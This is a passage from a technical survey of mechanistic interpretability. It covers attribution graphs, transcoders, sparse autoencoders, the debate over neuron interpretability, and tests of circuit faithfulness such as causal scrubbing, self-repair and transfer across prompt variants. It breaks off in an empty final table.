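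Haiku's graph for the prompt 36 + 59 shows one path that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the 6 in 36 made the model answer 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. But suppressing the features for the 9 in 59 gave 91, whereas adding 6 and 6 would have given 92. The last-digit path seems to be separate from the others, but the graph didn't predict the exact answers.

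Some of these confirmations are almost guaranteed because, with attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on the next follows from the same fixed weights that the researchers used to calculate the edge. If feature A activates B and B activates C, the real test is whether suppressing A also changes C and the output. For each supernode, the researchers also chose the end layer that had the largest effect on the output, and they often had to push features to large negative values. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the paths exist but weaker evidence of how strong they are.

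### How accurate the graphs are

The influence of the embeddings on the output, 0.9 in the small example above, is called the replacement score. It is the share of the output's input that one can trace back to the prompt rather than to an error node. On one example prompt, a graph from the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61, compared with 0.37 for a graph from per-layer transcoders, which imitate each MLP separately. The completeness scores were much closer, at 0.80 and 0.78.

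Path length could explain most of this difference. On another prompt, the average path from the input to the output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. If 80% of the input is explained at every step, 2.3 steps leave 0.8^2.3 ≈ 0.60, while 78% over 3.7 steps leaves 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40. This calculation is rough because the figures come from different prompts, but it suggests that the cross-layer graphs scored higher mainly because they had fewer steps. Having fewer steps is an advantage only if the model doesn't actually perform the ones left out.

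A different test is whether the graph predicts what happens when features change. Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured the change in later features. These changes had a correlation of 0.72 with the influence in the graph. Since constrained patching nearly guarantees the direct effects, this correlation probably overstates how well the graphs predict effects through longer chains of features.

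They also made the same change in the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the two models had changed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The two diverged further with each layer. The size of the change became much less accurate than its direction, especially with larger transcoders.

The cross-layer transcoder did not clearly outperform per-layer transcoders on this test. Per-layer transcoders were about as accurate on the directions and had a lower error one layer after the change, but their errors then grew somewhat faster. Short chains of features are therefore more reliable than long ones, whichever transcoder produced them.

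### What the graphs leave out

The new method's largest gap is that it doesn't explain why attention heads attend to particular words. In "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the next word is "Sally". Haiku's graph traces this to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that an attention head attended to that word because it came just after "Aunt". The older analysis of induction heads explained this, so for such prompts the new method explains less.

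The same happens with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to features active on option B, without showing how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Further experiments found three crucial features that mark the correct option, but the automatic graph did not include them.

One can in principle extend the graph to attention. The score that determines where a head looks is the product of a query and a key, and each is a sum over features. Ignoring normalisation, the score splits into one term for each pair:

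score = Σ_s Σ_r a_s b_r · (d_s W_Q) · (d_r W_K)

Here s indexes the features at the attending position and r indexes those at the position it attends to, a_s and b_r are their activations, and d_s and d_r are their output vectors. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 feature pairs for every head and every pair of positions. Several heads may also perform one function together, in which case explaining them separately could mislead. Other researchers have trained sparse autoencoders, described below, on the outputs of attention layers and used the resulting features to explain attention patterns.

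Error nodes leave a second gap. They send edges to later features but have no inputs, so a path traced backwards stops when it reaches one. In one test, Haiku refused a malware request whose letters and capitalization were scrambled. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from. Safety researchers often most want explanations for unusual text, where a transcoder trained on ordinary text is least reliable.

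The graphs also show only active features, but a model may give an answer because a feature was inactive. Haiku has features that make it decline to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. A graph for a question about Michael Jordan doesn't show this by default, because the suppressed features are inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found them by pairing prompts about known and unknown names, such as Michael Jordan and the invented "Michael Batkin", and studying the features active in at least one prompt of each pair. This method works when the researcher already knows what to compare.

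Features may be narrower than their labels suggest. Haiku completed 12 test prompts with "during", but no single feature was active on all 12. Features also became narrower as the transcoder grew. Grouping features into supernodes hides this within a single prompt, but it makes it harder to tell whether two prompts share a mechanism.

### Whether cross-layer transcoders skip real steps

A cross-layer feature can write directly to late layers. It can therefore represent a signal the original model maintains over many layers, but it can also bypass a computation the original model performs.

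Ameisen and colleagues themselves found a case where a cross-layer graph may misrepresent the model's mechanism. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph had a seven-step path through Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer graph reduced to features at layer 1, removing unnecessary repetition. But the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two groups strengthened each other. The cross-layer graph didn't show this interaction, so if it also happens in the original model, the cross-layer graph is wrong about the mechanism.

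A small network built by hand makes the problem easier to see. It has four inputs, each +1 or −1, and decides whether a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer calculates four values:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The second layer combines the four values into the answer:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

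This is 1 when both pairs differ and 0 otherwise. But it can be computed in one step instead of two, because only four of the 16 possible inputs give a 1 and a separate feature can recognise each of them. For a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, that feature is ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3). Four such features at the first layer can produce the correct second-layer output for all 16 inputs.

Researchers who trained a cross-layer transcoder on this network got such a shortcut. Its reconstruction was perfect, but none of its second-layer features were ever active. The network itself uses two steps. Blocking e, f, g and h from reaching the second layer makes the network always output 0, while the shortcut still works. The network and the shortcut also disagree on an input outside the 16, a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1, where the network gives 1 and the shortcut gives 0.

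The sparsity loss encourages such shortcuts. Suppose a feature with an activation of 1 writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers. Joined into one vector, these have length √4 = 2. If four separate features each wrote one of the vectors, their lengths would add up to 4. The single feature's penalty is about half that of the four features while tanh is roughly linear, and about a quarter once tanh levels off. Proposed remedies include measuring the length at each layer separately and adding the results, or letting a feature write only to the next few layers.

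Real models may not allow many shortcuts of this kind. A feature's value before the threshold is a sum, so for an addition problem it has one term for each number. It follows that

value(1, 4) + value(2, 3) = value(1, 3) + value(2, 4)

If the threshold is zero and a feature responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so no feature can recognise "the sum is 5" in one step from the two numbers. Haiku's graph has intermediate features for particular combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9. A transcoder could still produce the answer directly with one feature per combination, but there would soon be too many combinations.

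The evidence from language models is suggestive. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features at the first layer as at later ones, while similarly trained per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma 2 2B, the two methods also gave different accounts of how the model predicts the word "sell" in a well-known software licence. The per-layer graph included general features for lists of present-tense verbs, which were also active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. The cross-layer graph had no such features and made the prediction look like pure memorisation. Nobody knows the true circuit, so the per-layer graph could be the wrong one, but this disagreement is a good reason to test the intermediate step directly.

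### Sparse autoencoders and parameter decomposition

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a single vector inside the model, such as the residual stream after one layer, from a small number of features:

x ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

Here fᵢ is the activation of feature i and dᵢ is its direction. An early experiment split one layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, and a blinded evaluator rated the features much easier to interpret than the neurons.

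A circuit needs connections as well as features, and connections are harder to find with autoencoders than with transcoders. An autoencoder breaks down what the model represents at one point, while a transcoder breaks down the calculation between two points. To connect autoencoder features before and after an MLP, researchers have to trace the effect through the MLP's nonlinear neurons. They can estimate this effect with gradients, as attribution patching does for components, although the estimate again fails when the gradient is flat. However, autoencoders can work on the output of any component, including attention, and they don't require researchers to replace the MLPs with approximations.

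An autoencoder's features can look meaningful even if they aren't part of the model's learned computation. Autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights can also score well on common measures of interpretability, probably in part because some of the structure comes from the text itself. Comparing the results with those from a randomly weighted model is therefore a useful control.

Parameter decomposition splits the model's weights instead of its activations. It writes a weight matrix as a sum of simpler ones,

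W = W₁ + W₂ + … + W_n

and looks for a split in which only a few pieces matter on any one prompt. Suppose W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ. For an input x, the output is u₁(v₁·x) + u₂(v₂·x). If v₂·x is zero on a prompt, or later components ignore u₂, one can drop the second piece without changing the answer.

The pieces add up to the real weights, so the method doesn't need an imitation of the MLP. It can also split the matrices that determine which positions attention heads attend to. But countless splits give the same sum, and which one the method finds depends on the training objective. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues listed the method among approaches that had shown initial success only in small-scale settings.

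### Whether plain neurons are enough

The simplest alternative to learned features is the model's own neurons, which need no extra training. Ameisen and colleagues used them as a baseline, setting every neuron below a chosen activation to zero and varying the cut-off. Cross-layer transcoders did better than per-layer ones on reconstruction error, sparsity and interpretability, and both did substantially better than neurons. The researchers still expected neuron graphs to give useful insights.

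Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the American interpretability company Goodfire, made a much stronger case for neurons in an October 2026 essay. He argued that most neurons have one main job and that researchers had misread the evidence against this. A neuron in models like Qwen3-32B can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each end of this range is called a pole. According to his preliminary audit of that model, quoted by thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related ones, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

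The case depends on what counts as one job. One neuron in the essay responds to the letters "iy", to "diy" and to "do it yourself". Cammarata explains this as a single pattern that branched out during training. Someone else could say the neuron responds to two unrelated things, a string of letters and an idea.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed in November with a more detailed study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with many alternative MLPs per layer. Instead of asking only whether the texts that activate a neuron look alike, they traced which earlier neurons drive it and how later ones use its output. They report that most neurons have either one role or one that far outweighs the others. They also report four numerical results:

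- Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.
- From a written description of a neuron, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage, when the alternative was random text.
- Simulating a neuron's strong activations from its description undid 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the damage that could be undone.
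- Using the descriptions, the researchers' AI agents wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The second result is weaker than it sounds, because random text seldom has anything to do with a neuron's subject, so a vague description may be enough to tell the two apart. The other results, especially the simulation, are harder to achieve with a vague description.

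These findings don't directly contradict Anthropic's. Anthropic ranked neurons against transcoder features, while most of Goodfire's results concern how well one can describe a neuron in itself. Neurons could be easy to describe and still rank below features. Even in GPT-2 small, which has 36,864 MLP neurons, the remaining 7.8% of activations would be about 2,900 per token, compared with 88 active features in the 18-layer model's largest transcoder. The cut-off also matters, because Anthropic's baseline set everything below a threshold to zero. That would also remove strong negative activations, which Tigges and colleagues found have much of the influence.

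But a neuron circuit doesn't need every active neuron. Arora and colleagues chose neurons by their estimated effect on the behaviour and needed only about 200 for verb agreement. This suggests that part of the disagreement comes from how researchers select neurons.

Critics have focused on the October essay's larger claims. Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL in 2023, and some readers judged progress by the new 90% figure. thezvi objects that the two figures aren't comparable. For GPT-2 XL, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a new estimate of about 70%, from a random sample of 500 neurons. That is still a large increase, though the tools had also changed.

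Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* quotes him as calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

He also doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete account of a neuron. Hindustan Times reports his worry that a neuron with an obvious everyday meaning could have a different, dangerous role in combination with another. The small loss from removing weak activations doesn't rule this out, because it is an average over many tokens and a rare behaviour that depends on those activations would hardly affect it.

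## Testing whether the isolated part works as it does in the model

Researchers who isolate part of a model usually claim that the part is enough to produce the behaviour, that the model needs it for the behaviour, and that it works as they describe. Each claim needs its own experiment, because a part can pass one test and fail another.

| Claim | Experiment | Result if the claim holds |
|---|---|---|
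| Sufficiency | Keep the part and ablate everything else | The behaviour remains |
| Necessity | Ablate the part and keep everything else | The behaviour disappears |
| Mechanism | Make the same internal change in the part and in the whole model | Both outputs change in the same way |

The faithfulness scores in earlier sections measure only sufficiency. For an attribution graph, all three experiments have to use the original model, because the replacement model only approximates the original.

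### Two circuits that agree on every output

Suppose a model receives a number x, which is either 1 or −1, and two components copy it:

p = x, q = x

output = clip(3p + q)

Clip turns any value above 1 into 1 and any value below −1 into −1, so the output always equals x. Each component averages 0 over the two inputs, so mean ablation and zero ablation are the same here.

Circuit P keeps only p and outputs clip(3x) = x. Circuit Q keeps only q and outputs clip(x) = x. Both reproduce the model's output exactly, so both are sufficient. Neither is necessary, because when either p or q is missing, the model still gives the right answer through the other.

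The mechanism test tells them apart. The researcher keeps x = 1 but sets one component to −1, the value it takes on the other input. A circuit that lacks that component predicts no change.

| Change | Model's output | Circuit P | Circuit Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| p set to −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| q set to −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Circuit P predicts the model's response to both changes, and circuit Q predicts neither. But P is an incomplete explanation, because if the researcher sets p to 0, the model still outputs 1 through q, while P outputs 0.

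The size of the change also affects how much a test tells us about P. Setting q to −10 changes the model's output to −1, which P fails to predict. Since q never reaches −10 on a real input, that failure is weak evidence against P as an account of how the model normally works.

Several circuits in a trained network can also reproduce the same behaviour, and so pass the same test. Méloux and colleagues (2025) found this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check every candidate circuit. They also found that a single circuit could have several interpretations.

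Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but repeated searches can show whether several different ones score well. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* reports 30 runs of EAP-IG on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. The runs produced 30 different circuits of 963 edges each, which on average matched the model's answers on 98% of new prompts. A high score therefore doesn't identify a single circuit, though the 30 may share most of their edges.

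### Completeness and minimality

Completeness and minimality, which Wang and colleagues introduced with their indirect-object circuit, help to rule out some of these alternatives. Put F for the average score, M for the model and C for the circuit. A circuit is complete if

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| is small for every set K of components in C

In the example with x = 1, let K contain only p. Circuit P then outputs 0 while the model outputs 1, so P is incomplete. A circuit with both p and q is complete.

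A circuit is minimal if every component v makes a difference in at least one situation:

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)| is large for some set K of other components in C

If the circuit contains both p and q, removing only p doesn't change the output, because q still supplies the answer. But if K contains q, removing p as well lowers the output from 1 to 0. Without K, any component with a backup would fail the definition.

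Completeness has to hold for every subset of a circuit's components, whereas minimality needs only one suitable subset for each component. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test completeness on only a sample. The subsets with the largest gaps mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers couldn't explain them. When they searched for the worst case, they found similarly large gaps for the smaller circuit without backup and negative heads, so by this test the full circuit was no more complete.

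### Testing what each component carries

A circuit diagram usually comes with a description of what each component does. Causal scrubbing, a method that Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues published in 2022, tests this description as well as the choice of components. It works as follows:

1. State which information each component carries, according to the hypothesis.
2. Replace the component's output with its output on another prompt that agrees with the first in that information but can differ in everything else.
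3. Replace the output of any component that supposedly doesn't matter with its output on a random prompt.
4. Measure how much of the behaviour remains.

For example, suppose the hypothesis is that the S-inhibition heads carry only the position of the repeated name. One could run the model on "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and replace these heads' outputs with their outputs on "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Bob gave a drink to". The second name is the repeated one in both sentences, so if the hypothesis is right, the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" should stay the same.

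Wang and colleagues found that these heads also send a weaker signal for the name itself. The hypothesis is therefore incomplete, and replacing the heads' outputs should weaken the preference. An ordinary ablation would show that the heads matter but wouldn't reveal this gap.

A vague hypothesis passes causal scrubbing easily. If the hypothesis is that a component depends on every word of the prompt, the test can only replace the component's activation with one from the same prompt, so nothing changes. A good result is therefore informative only if the hypothesis allows replacements from substantially different prompts.

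### Hypothesis tests for circuits

How close is close enough? Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced this judgement with statistical tests. Three of them describe an ideal circuit:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the model should each get the higher score about equally often. With Δ for the circuit's score minus the model's score on a prompt, the condition is |P(Δ > 0) − ½| < 0.1. The circuit should therefore beat the model on between 40% and 60% of prompts.
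- **Independence.** Once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's scores should have no statistical relation to the intact model's scores.
- **Minimality.** Removing an edge from the circuit should do more damage than removing an irrelevant one. For comparison, the researchers add random paths to the circuit and measure the effect of removing an edge from them. An edge is unnecessary if its effect isn't larger than about 90% of these.

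They applied the tests to six circuits that earlier researchers had found or built. Two came from tiny transformers with algorithms compiled into them, two from GPT-2 small, and the other two, the induction and docstring circuits, from small trained transformers. A docstring is the description of a function in Python code.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
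| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring completion | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The minimality failures were substantial. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges in the indirect-object circuit, and about half of those in the circuit for later years, with little effect on faithfulness.

Some passes are weaker evidence than others. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the model, not by how much, so a circuit that scores far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest would pass. A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when the data show no clear violation, which can also happen because there are too few data. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the tests miss a real violation.

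Two further tests compare a circuit with random circuits instead of an ideal. The indirect-object and later-year circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. This shows that the circuits aren't arbitrary, though it is less surprising than it sounds, because a random selection of that size can easily miss an edge the behaviour depends on.

In the tests of necessity, removing any of the four trained circuits did more damage than removing the same number of edges from the rest of the model. But when the replacement values came from corrupted prompts, removing the indirect-object or later-year circuit also did more damage than replacing the whole model's values. This didn't happen when the replacement values were zeros. Replacing all the values amounts to an ordinary run on the corrupted prompt, while replacing only the circuit's values mixes two prompts,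 which may push the score further away. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge it.

### Circuits that fail when run alone

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, used a harsher sufficiency test. They set everything outside the circuit to zero and counted how often the circuit still chose the right answer. They then tested what they call functional completeness by removing the circuit and measuring the accuracy of the rest of the model.

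They compared ACDC with their own method, DiscoGP, on GPT-2 small. DiscoGP trains masks over edges and individual weights. The training aims for a circuit that gives the model's answer when run alone, and for a remaining model that assigns equal probability to each candidate answer. The table gives accuracy in percent for circuits that keep 2% to 3% of the edges.

| Task | ACDC circuit alone | Model without ACDC circuit | DiscoGP circuit alone | Model without DiscoGP circuit |
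|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 51.6 | 50.6 | 100 | 49.2 |
| Grammatical agreement | 85.2 | 54.6 | 98.0 | 26.0 |
| Factual questions | 0.1 | 5.0 | 98.5 | 0.3 |

ACDC's indirect-object circuit failed the sufficiency test because it could barely do the task alone, scoring close to the 50% or so expected from guessing between the two names. It passed the necessity test because removing it brought the model down to chance.

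Yu and colleagues argue that patching hides such failures because it leaves too much information in the rest of the model. They compared what each edge carried on the clean prompt with what it carried after patching. On the indirect-object task, the average cosine similarity between the two was 0.996 when the replacement came from another prompt in the dataset, and 0.597 when it came from an unrelated sentence.

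A high cosine similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because two prompts with the same structure share most of their content. Their vectors can be very similar even if the small difference between them holds all the information about which name is right. For example, the vectors (20, 1) and (20, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.995, even though their second numbers have opposite signs.

The comparison also favours DiscoGP, which was trained under the same conditions as the test. ACDC chose its edges while the rest of the model carried values from corrupted prompts, and the test removed those values. ACDC's score of 51.6% therefore shows that its circuit relies on values from the rest of the model, but it doesn't show that the circuit has the wrong edges.

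DiscoGP's 100% doesn't show that its edges are right either. Masking individual weights gives the method enough freedom to create a small network that solves the task differently from the full model. On grammatical agreement, the model without DiscoGP's circuit chose the right word only 26% of the time. If guessing between two words gives 50%, the remaining model picks the wrong word more often than chance, so it still contains information about the answer.

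### Self-repair

Necessity tests have the opposite weakness, because the rest of the model can behave differently after an ablation. The backup name movers were an early example, and Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused them.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. The model completed factual statements, such as which sport a named person plays. For every layer, they measured two effects on the logit of the model's preferred answer:

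- The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit through the unembedding.
- The total effect is how much the logit changes when one ablates the layer and lets all later layers recompute.

The direct effect was larger than the total effect for most prompts and layers. This is unexpected, because an ablation can also disrupt later layers, which should make the total effect larger. The two measures agreed poorly except in the late layers.

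In their examples, the difference came from attention layer 20 and many of the late MLPs. When they ablated attention layer 18, layer 20 contributed more to the right answer than it normally does, while the other attention layers hardly changed. These late MLPs normally lower the logit of the preferred answer, and they lowered it less after the ablation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this from whole layers to individual heads, and from factual prompts to ordinary training text. They define

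self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. A researcher who looked only at the ablation would underestimate the head's direct contribution by more than half.

Self-repair occurred in several families of models and mainly affected heads in the later layers. It varied widely between heads, and between tokens for the same head. Sometimes it overcorrected, so removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit. Because of this variation, no fixed correction can recover a head's true effect from an ablation.

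Part of the compensation comes from the final layer normalisation, which doesn't replace the head's function at all. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter. This lowers the scale by which the normalisation divides the stream from S to S′, and so enlarges everything that remains:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect of 0.5 disappears, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, so the 2% change in scale makes the drop 0.19 smaller than the head's direct effect.

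Rushing and Nanda estimate that when a head is removed, normalisation makes up for around 30% of its direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as a rough indication. For one head in Pythia-160M, they looked at the 2% of tokens where it mattered most. Replacing the head's output with values from other text lowered the normalisation scale on 91% of these tokens, compared with 99% when they used its mean and 100% when they used zeros. They suggest avoiding zeros or holding the normalisation fixed during the ablation.

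Another part comes from neurons that normally counteract the head. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3, even though no backup has taken over. The head's net contribution was 0.3, which its direct effect of 1 overstated.

A few neurons usually accounted for much of the repair in the final MLP. In Llama 7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, a single neuron often made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect. But the neurons differed from prompt to prompt, so ablating a fixed list of backup neurons can't prevent self-repair. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important for repairing a particular head on more than 16% of tokens.

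Rushing and Nanda find that self-repair is less damaging to circuit analysis than it could be. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so an important one still stands out even if self-repair hides part of its effect. The risk of missing a component is greater when it is near the threshold for inclusion, and on narrow tasks where the repair is almost complete. Researchers could have missed the name movers this way, because removing them hardly changed the logit difference. Measuring a component's direct effect as well as the effect of ablating it helps to find such cases, because a large gap between the two indicates self-repair.

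### Patches that use a dormant pathway

A patch can also produce the expected output through a route the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* The problem arises when a researcher patches only one direction of an internal vector.

A network with three hidden values is enough to show it:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

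output = 2h₂ + h₃

The output always equals x, and x reaches it only through h₃. The value h₁ has no effect on the output. The value h₂ would have an effect, but it is 0 on every input, so the pathway is dormant.

Suppose a researcher runs the network on x = 1 and patches in the value from a run on x = 5, along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The hidden values are (1, 0, 1) in the first run and (5, 0, 5) in the second. Along the chosen direction, they differ by (2, 2, 0), so patching changes the first run's values to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as the network gives for x = 5.

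The direction doesn't include h₃, the only value the network uses, even though the patch looks perfect. The difference in h₁ activated h₂, which changed the output. Patching the values separately shows this. Patching h₁ alone leaves the output at 1. Patching h₂ alone does too, because h₂ is 0 in both runs. Patching h₃ alone changes the output to 5.

Researchers dispute how often this matters in language models. In a published reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues (2024) argued that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under the definition Makelov and colleagues used. They attributed the cases seen in practice to how the patches had been trained and evaluated. A real signal can be spread over many dimensions, some of which don't affect the output, so a direction with an inactive part may still represent a real signal. But a successful patch along a learned direction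 doesn't prove that the direction represents one. Replacing a component's whole output avoids this particular problem, because the component itself produced the replacement vector.

### When the more faithful circuit is the worse one

Researchers use the same ablations to search for a circuit and to test the finished one, so a flaw in the score can lead them to the wrong circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, a preprint from October 2026, examines how often this happens.

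The researchers began with 14 known circuits. Four were published circuits from trained language models, including the ones for indirect objects and later years. The other ten came from small models built to contain a known mechanism. The researchers then made alternatives of the same size by replacing some of a circuit's components, from just one to three-quarters of them, with components from outside it.

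They then gave each circuit two scores. The faithfulness score was based on the KL divergence between the circuit's output distribution and the model's on 100 prompts. The behavioural score was how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model on 100 other prompts. For later years, it was how often the circuit gave a valid year. A pair of circuits was misranked if the one with the better faithfulness score had the worse behavioural score.

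When the replacement values came from other prompts, the faithfulness score misranked edited circuits in 4.4% to 7.8% of comparisons on the four tasks in trained language models, and in 0.7% to 16.3% on the ten artificial models. When the replacement values were zeros, the rate on the later-years task rose from 4.4% to 53.4%, which is no better than chance.

The researchers repeated the comparison with circuits from four automated searches, including a learned edge mask. The table covers the four tasks in trained language models. The loss is how many percentage points lower the preferred circuit's behavioural score was than the other circuit's, averaged over only the misranked pairs.

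| Search method | Misranked, values from other prompts | Average loss | Misranked, zeros | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 | 44.1% | 4.07 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 | 37.6% | 1.44 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 | 39.9% | 1.40 |
| Learned mask | 13.2% | 1.96 | 42.9% | 11.75 |

The loss of 11.75 points, the worst in the table, applies only to circuits from the learned mask, scored with zeros. When values from other prompts were used instead of zeros, the average loss was below 2 points for every method, so most of those mistakes were choices between circuits of similar quality. Using the logit difference or probability instead of KL divergence gave similar error rates.

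The behavioural score isn't a neutral standard either. It also comes from running the circuit with the rest of the model replaced, always with values from other prompts, so some disagreement with a score based on zeros is expected. The better circuit in a pair is also just the one that better reproduces the model's behaviour, and it may not be closer to the model's mechanism.

The published docstring circuit had passed Shi and colleagues' minimality test, but here it gave the model's answer on only 34% of new prompts. A circuit can therefore have no clearly unnecessary edges and still leave out much of what the model uses.

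To find out why misranking happens, the researchers took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the signals that the circuits would receive in the intact model. They tried up to 50 selections of signals for each pair and counted a success only if the same selection also corrected the ranking on new prompts. They succeeded for 96 pairs. For 60 of these, they needed to restore only about 5% of the groups of incoming connections, typically the excluded inputs to a single component.

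Because the circuits themselves didn't change, this is good evidence that the replaced signals contributed to the wrong rankings. Restoring those signals isn't a better way to score circuits, though, since they may contain information that the circuit couldn't compute alone. When two circuits score similarly, it is useful to restore the inputs to one component at a time and see whether the ranking depends on a signal that neither circuit includes.

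## Whether a circuit holds for other prompts and other models

A circuit can pass the tests of sufficiency, necessity and mechanism on one set of prompts and still fail when someone rewords the task. Researchers in most circuit studies want to draw a conclusion about the task, or about language models in general, so the circuit also has to work on prompts and models they did not use to find it.

### How to test transfer between prompts

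New prompts from the same templates are a weak test, because only the names and objects change. A stronger test uses variants of the task that each change one thing, such as the word order:

1. Write the variants and set aside some prompts from each for testing.
2. Search for a circuit on each variant separately, with the same method and the same number of edges.
3. Run every circuit on every variant's test prompts.
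4. Compare each circuit with the one found on the variant being tested.

The last step gives a shortfall for each pair of variants i and j:

shortfall from i to j = f(C_j, j) − f(C_i, j)

Here f(C, j) is the faithfulness of circuit C on variant j. Both terms use the same test prompts, so the transferred circuit isn't penalised when a variant is hard for any circuit of that size.

The usual measure of shared structure is Jaccard similarity, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 70 have a similarity of 70/130 = 0.54. Two circuits that each contain a random 5% of a model's edges have a similarity of about 0.026.

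Counting the edges two circuits share doesn't measure how faithful one circuit is under the other's conditions. The 30 edges missing from the other circuit might include the only one that carries the answer to the output, or the model might not need any of them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares circuits found on prompts with more and less frequent words. On two tasks, its measure of how well a circuit works under another condition stayed between 0.81 and 0.99.

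A high transfer score is informative only if the test can detect a real difference. The same paper therefore includes a task with two known routes. One token at the start of the prompt determines whether the model should copy the answer from the prompt or recall it from a memorised table. In six models trained on this task, circuits transferred well within a route and poorly between routes.

### Seven versions of the indirect-object task

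Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, applied such a test to GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote seven variants of the indirect-object task:

| Variant | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient first | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary |
| Giver first | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary |
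| Both orders | A mixture of the two above | Mary |
| Passive | When Mary and John went to the store, John was given a drink by | Mary |
| Extra sentence | When Mary and John …, Mary was on the phone. John gave a drink to | Mary |
| Three people | When Mary, John and Sam …, John and Mary gave a drink to | Sam |
| Letters | When Person X and Person Y …, Person X gave a drink to Person | Y |

The extra sentence also repeats Mary's name, like the one Wang and colleagues used to mislead GPT-2 small. GPT-2 small got 68% of these prompts right and Llama got all of them right, so Llama can't be relying only on which name is repeated.

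The other tasks were addition, continuing a repeated sequence, and recalling which object is in which box ("The cup is in box A and the pen is in box B. Box A contains the"). For each variant, the researchers ran EAP-IG on 600 prompts, kept the top 5% of edges, and tested the circuit on 200 more. They counted a transfer as failed if the shortfall was larger than resampling the test prompts would usually produce.

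Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in only one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. They transferred both ways for all nine pairs of sequence variants, but for only 3 of the 21 indirect-object pairs. The table shows the seven pairs that failed in both directions. Each cell gives the faithfulness of the variant's own circuit, then that of the other variant's circuit.

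| Model | Variants A and B | Tested on A | Tested on B | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
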